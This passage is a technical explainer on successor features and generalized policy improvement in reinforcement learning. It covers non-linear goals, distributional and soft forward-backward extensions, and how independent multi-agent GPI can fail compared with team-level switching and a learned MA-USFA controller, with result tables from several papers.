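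The earlier *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats the old forecasts as noisy measurements of the new environment's successor features. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. This makes most sense for small changes. If a door has closed, forecasts for every route through it are wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't resemble random noise.

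### Coffee and food, but only if both

Suppose a traveller wants coffee and food, but gets no benefit from one without the other. A day with only coffee, with counts (1, 0), should score 0, and so should a day with only food, with counts (0, 1), so the weights on coffee and food must both be 0. But a day with both then also scores 0, when it should score 1, so no weighted sum of the counts can represent this goal.

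Applying a non-linear formula to the successor features does not help, because they are averages over possible futures. For example, a traveller who needs both a café and a bakery to be open might have two routes that each pass a café and then a bakery. On the first route, both are open on half of all days and both are closed on the rest. On the second, exactly one is open each day, with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, both routes have successor features of (0.5, 0.5), but the first satisfies the traveller on half of all days and the second never does.

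Coffee and food arrive at different steps here, so the agent needs a memory as well as a new feature. If they could arrive in the same step, a feature that equals 1 when they do would be enough. The designer can extend the state to record whether the traveller already has coffee or food, each separately, and add a feature that equals 1 on the step that completes the pair. The goal is then an ordinary reward with a weight of 1 on that feature. The feature's forecast is 0.5 for the first route and 0 for the second.

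This makes the state space up to four times as large, or up to 2^m times as large for m items. Even with this memory, GPI may not achieve the goal. If one stored policy only fetches coffee, the other only fetches food, and both items are several steps away, neither policy would collect both from the start. Every first action then has a value of 0, so GPI has no basis for choosing among them. The agent needs either a stored policy that collects both items or a learned controller, such as the option keyboard, that can select coffee first and then food.

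### Storing a distribution over features

When the non-linearity lies within a single step, the agent can store more than an average. *Successor Feature Representations* defines

ξ^π(s, a, φ) = the sum over k ≥ 0 of γ^k × P(the features at step k equal φ),

which is the expected discounted number of times that each combination of features will occur. For any reward R that depends on the features, the action value is the sum of R(φ) × ξ^π(s, a, φ) over all combinations. GPI works as before, with a bound of the same form.

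The experiments used four rooms containing boxes and triangles, each orange or blue. The features recorded colour and shape separately. Weights on these features can favour orange objects and boxes, but they cannot represent the goal of collecting orange boxes and blue triangles while avoiding the other two types. The best linear fit to this goal gives every object a value of 0.

Agents learned 300 tasks in sequence, with random rewards for each type of object. When a linear function fit the rewards closely, ordinary successor features did about as well as the new method. When the fit was poor, ordinary successor features earned less than half as much reward as the new method. In a driving environment where rewards depended on preferred distances to three markers, the new method did best, and ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning with no transfer.

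In the four rooms, ordinary successor features could express the same rewards if each type of object had its own feature. The method offers more when features are continuous, but it then has to divide each feature's range into bins. If the reward is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the agent can handle the features one at a time. Otherwise, it needs a forecast for every combination of bins. With 11 bins per feature, that is 1,331 combinations for three features and about 214 million for eight.

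The two routes to coffee and food also have identical values of ξ. On each route, coffee arrives alone at one step with probability 0.5, and food arrives alone at the next step with probability 0.5. The sum doesn't show whether coffee and food arrive on the same day, so this goal still requires a memory.

### Goals about the whole pattern of behaviour

Some goals concern how an agent divides its time, such as exploring evenly or matching an expert's behavior. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) covers any objective that is a differentiable function of the agent's expected discounted visits to states and actions. Ordinary rewards are the special case in which this function is a weighted sum.

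Standard FB struggles with such goals because its policies are deterministic. A deterministic policy is always enough for an ordinary reward, but it can fall short here. For example, if an agent has one state and two actions and should use both equally, the best policy picks each action with probability 1/2, while a deterministic policy always picks the same one.

Soft FB therefore rewards randomness during training. The policy for code z maximises

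F(s, a, z) · z + (1 − ‖z‖) × (expected future randomness of its actions),

where ‖z‖, the length of the code, is between 0 and 1. A code of length 0 gives completely random actions, and codes close to length 1 give nearly deterministic ones. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, if training is exact and the codes are large enough, some code comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for any of these objectives.

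The theorem gives no method for finding that code. In the first experiments, the researchers drew 1,024 codes at random, estimated which states each policy would visit, and ran the policy with the best estimated score. They could calculate the visits from F and B, but a separate generative model was more accurate. The table gives scores with that model in a simple environment where the agent chooses a point on its first move and stays there.

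| Objective | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a randomised expert | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Even exploration | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust objective | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Average over all seven objectives | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Without the generative model, soft FB averaged only 0.63, so much of the benefit depends on this extra training. The result with a constraint also varied widely between the three runs.

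On simulated robots, soft FB improved on FB more when the objective measured both states and actions than when it measured states alone. When a walker had to match a randomised expert's states and actions, the mismatch fell from 9.40 with FB to 1.48 with soft FB. When only the states counted, it barely changed, from 5.35 to 5.25. The other robots showed a similar pattern, with moderate gains on states alone. Much of the advantage therefore comes from reproducing the randomness of the expert's actions.

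Supporting a wider range of goals did not reduce performance on ordinary rewards, where soft FB with little randomness matched or exceeded FB. A larger code would make the random search harder and, Bagatella and colleagues suggest, may require better optimisation methods.

### Two robots and two corridors

Each agent's teammates are part of its environment. If they change their behaviour, the environment's dynamics change and the agent's stored successor features go out of date, even though nothing physical has changed. This can happen whenever several agents apply GPI at once.

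Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, can each take the left or the right corridor. If they choose the same one, they block each other and deliver nothing. Otherwise, each robot's reward is the number of parcels it delivers.

| A | B | A's parcels | B's parcels | Total | In the library? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 10 | 9 | 19 | Yes |
| Right | Left | 8 | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| Left | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
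| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Under the first stored policy, A goes left and is forecast to deliver 10 parcels, while B goes right and is forecast to deliver 9. Under the second, A goes right for 8 and B goes left for 10. Each robot applies GPI to its own forecasts, so both go left and deliver nothing, although either stored policy would have delivered at least 18 parcels. A's forecast of 10 assumed that B would go right, and B's forecast of 10 assumed that A would go right.

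Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that this can happen with any number of agents from two up, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the shared state. In their example, two agents make two moves each. The stored joint policies return 287 and 213, and the best possible return is 321. The agents return 268 when they choose independently. One agent's estimated contribution was 134, but it contributed only 93 because its teammate's choice had led the team to a different state. Every state has a single best joint action, so the agents are not failing to agree on one of several equally good plans.

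Zhao and Li describe such a policy as worse than every policy in the library, but their proof shows only that it is worse than the best one. In their example it is worth 268, which is more than the library policy worth 213. Such a policy can be worse than every policy in the library, as the two robots show. This also happens in Zhao and Li's example if the library contains only the policy worth 287, because the agents still make the same choices.

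Independent GPI is safe if no agent's movements affect another's and the team's reward is a sum of separate individual rewards. Each agent then has its own problem, and the original theorem applies to it. Traffic lights do not meet this condition, because cars released at one junction arrive at the next.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapts GPI to two-player games in which the players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper gives a bound on the transfer error that depends on how similar the games are. In a pursuit game, the method succeeded more often and found more efficient paths than the baselines.

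### Switching the whole team together

A safer rule is to compare the stored joint policies by their total value for the team and have every agent follow the best one. The team can repeat this comparison in every state. In the warehouse, both robots follow the first policy and deliver 19 parcels.

The guarantee holds because all the agents follow the same stored policy at each step, so the forecasts match what their teammates will do. The team can be treated mathematically as a single agent whose actions are combinations of individual actions, so the proof of policy improvement still applies.

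Ordinary GPI over all combinations of actions has the same guarantee and can find combinations that no stored policy uses. In Zhao and Li's example, it reaches the optimum of 321. But with five actions each, two agents have 25 combinations and ten agents have almost 10 million. Switching together avoids this search, but the team can only do what some stored policy does in that state, so it cannot meet a goal that requires a new division of roles.

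Zhao and Li call it "unconditionally safe" for agents to switch policies together, but this still requires correct values. They tested it on a small grid where blocked agents received a penalty that the features did not include. With four stored policies, the team's return was about 31.2. Adding a policy that looked good but caused collisions reduced the return to 7.08, even though the four better policies were still in the library. The team kept choosing the new policy because its forecasts left out the collisions.

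### A learned way to combine agents

Zhao and Li's alternative, MA-USFA, has two layers. The lower layer gives each agent a USFA that also receives a summary of its teammates' reward weights, so its forecasts reflect their goals. The upper layer is a learned controller that chooses which stored policy each agent should follow in the current state. It starts by copying independent GPI, then learns corrections from the team's rewards. After training on a range of goals, it handles new reward weights without further learning.

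The next table gives the team's return on the grid when two agents tried to use the same area. The collision probability is the chance that they block each other when they choose the same cell.

| Collision probability | Switching together | Independent GPI | MA-USFA | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
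| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

Independent GPI was the best method when collisions were impossible and by far the worst when they were certain. With five agents and certain collisions, its return was −37, compared with 47 for switching together and 66 for MA-USFA.

The learned controller has no guarantee of its own. Zhao and Li argue that it should at least match either fixed rule, because it starts from one of them and learns only improvements, but training does not ensure this. At a collision probability of 0.5, it did slightly worse than switching together. In a second table for the same library and setting, its result is only 28.3.

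The large test used a simulated Manhattan grid of 28 by 7 junctions, with one agent controlling the lights at each of the 196 junctions. The four features were queue length, waiting time, pressure (a measure of congestion) and speed. In one task all the junctions shared the same weights, and in the other each junction had its own, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the default values. Each agent received information only from its direct neighbours.

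| Weights | Method | Return | Completed trips | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Switching together | 1,993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Shared | Independent GPI | 2,009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared | MA-USFA | 2,165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different | Switching together | 1,527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different | Independent GPI | 1,515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different | MA-USFA | 1,650 | 483 | 5.48 |

MA-USFA completed about 40% more trips than the better fixed rule, but its return was only about 8% higher. With shared weights, its average travel time was 288 seconds, the longest of the three. Zhao and Li attribute this to long trips that the other methods never finished, which do not count toward those methods' averages.

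The test shows that a learned controller can coordinate nearly two hundred agents under different weights. But the weights never changed sign and varied only moderately, so the test did not cover very different goals. It also included no agents retrained for each task, so the finding that MA-USFA matches retraining comes only from the small grid.

The traffic results also show that the safe rule can fail with learned values. With one stored policy, switching together just runs that policy, which returned 2,032. When the researchers enlarged the library to five policies, the return fell to 1,993. With exact values, the team could not have done worse than any policy it already had. The features expressed the reward exactly, so the likely cause is error in the learned successor features.
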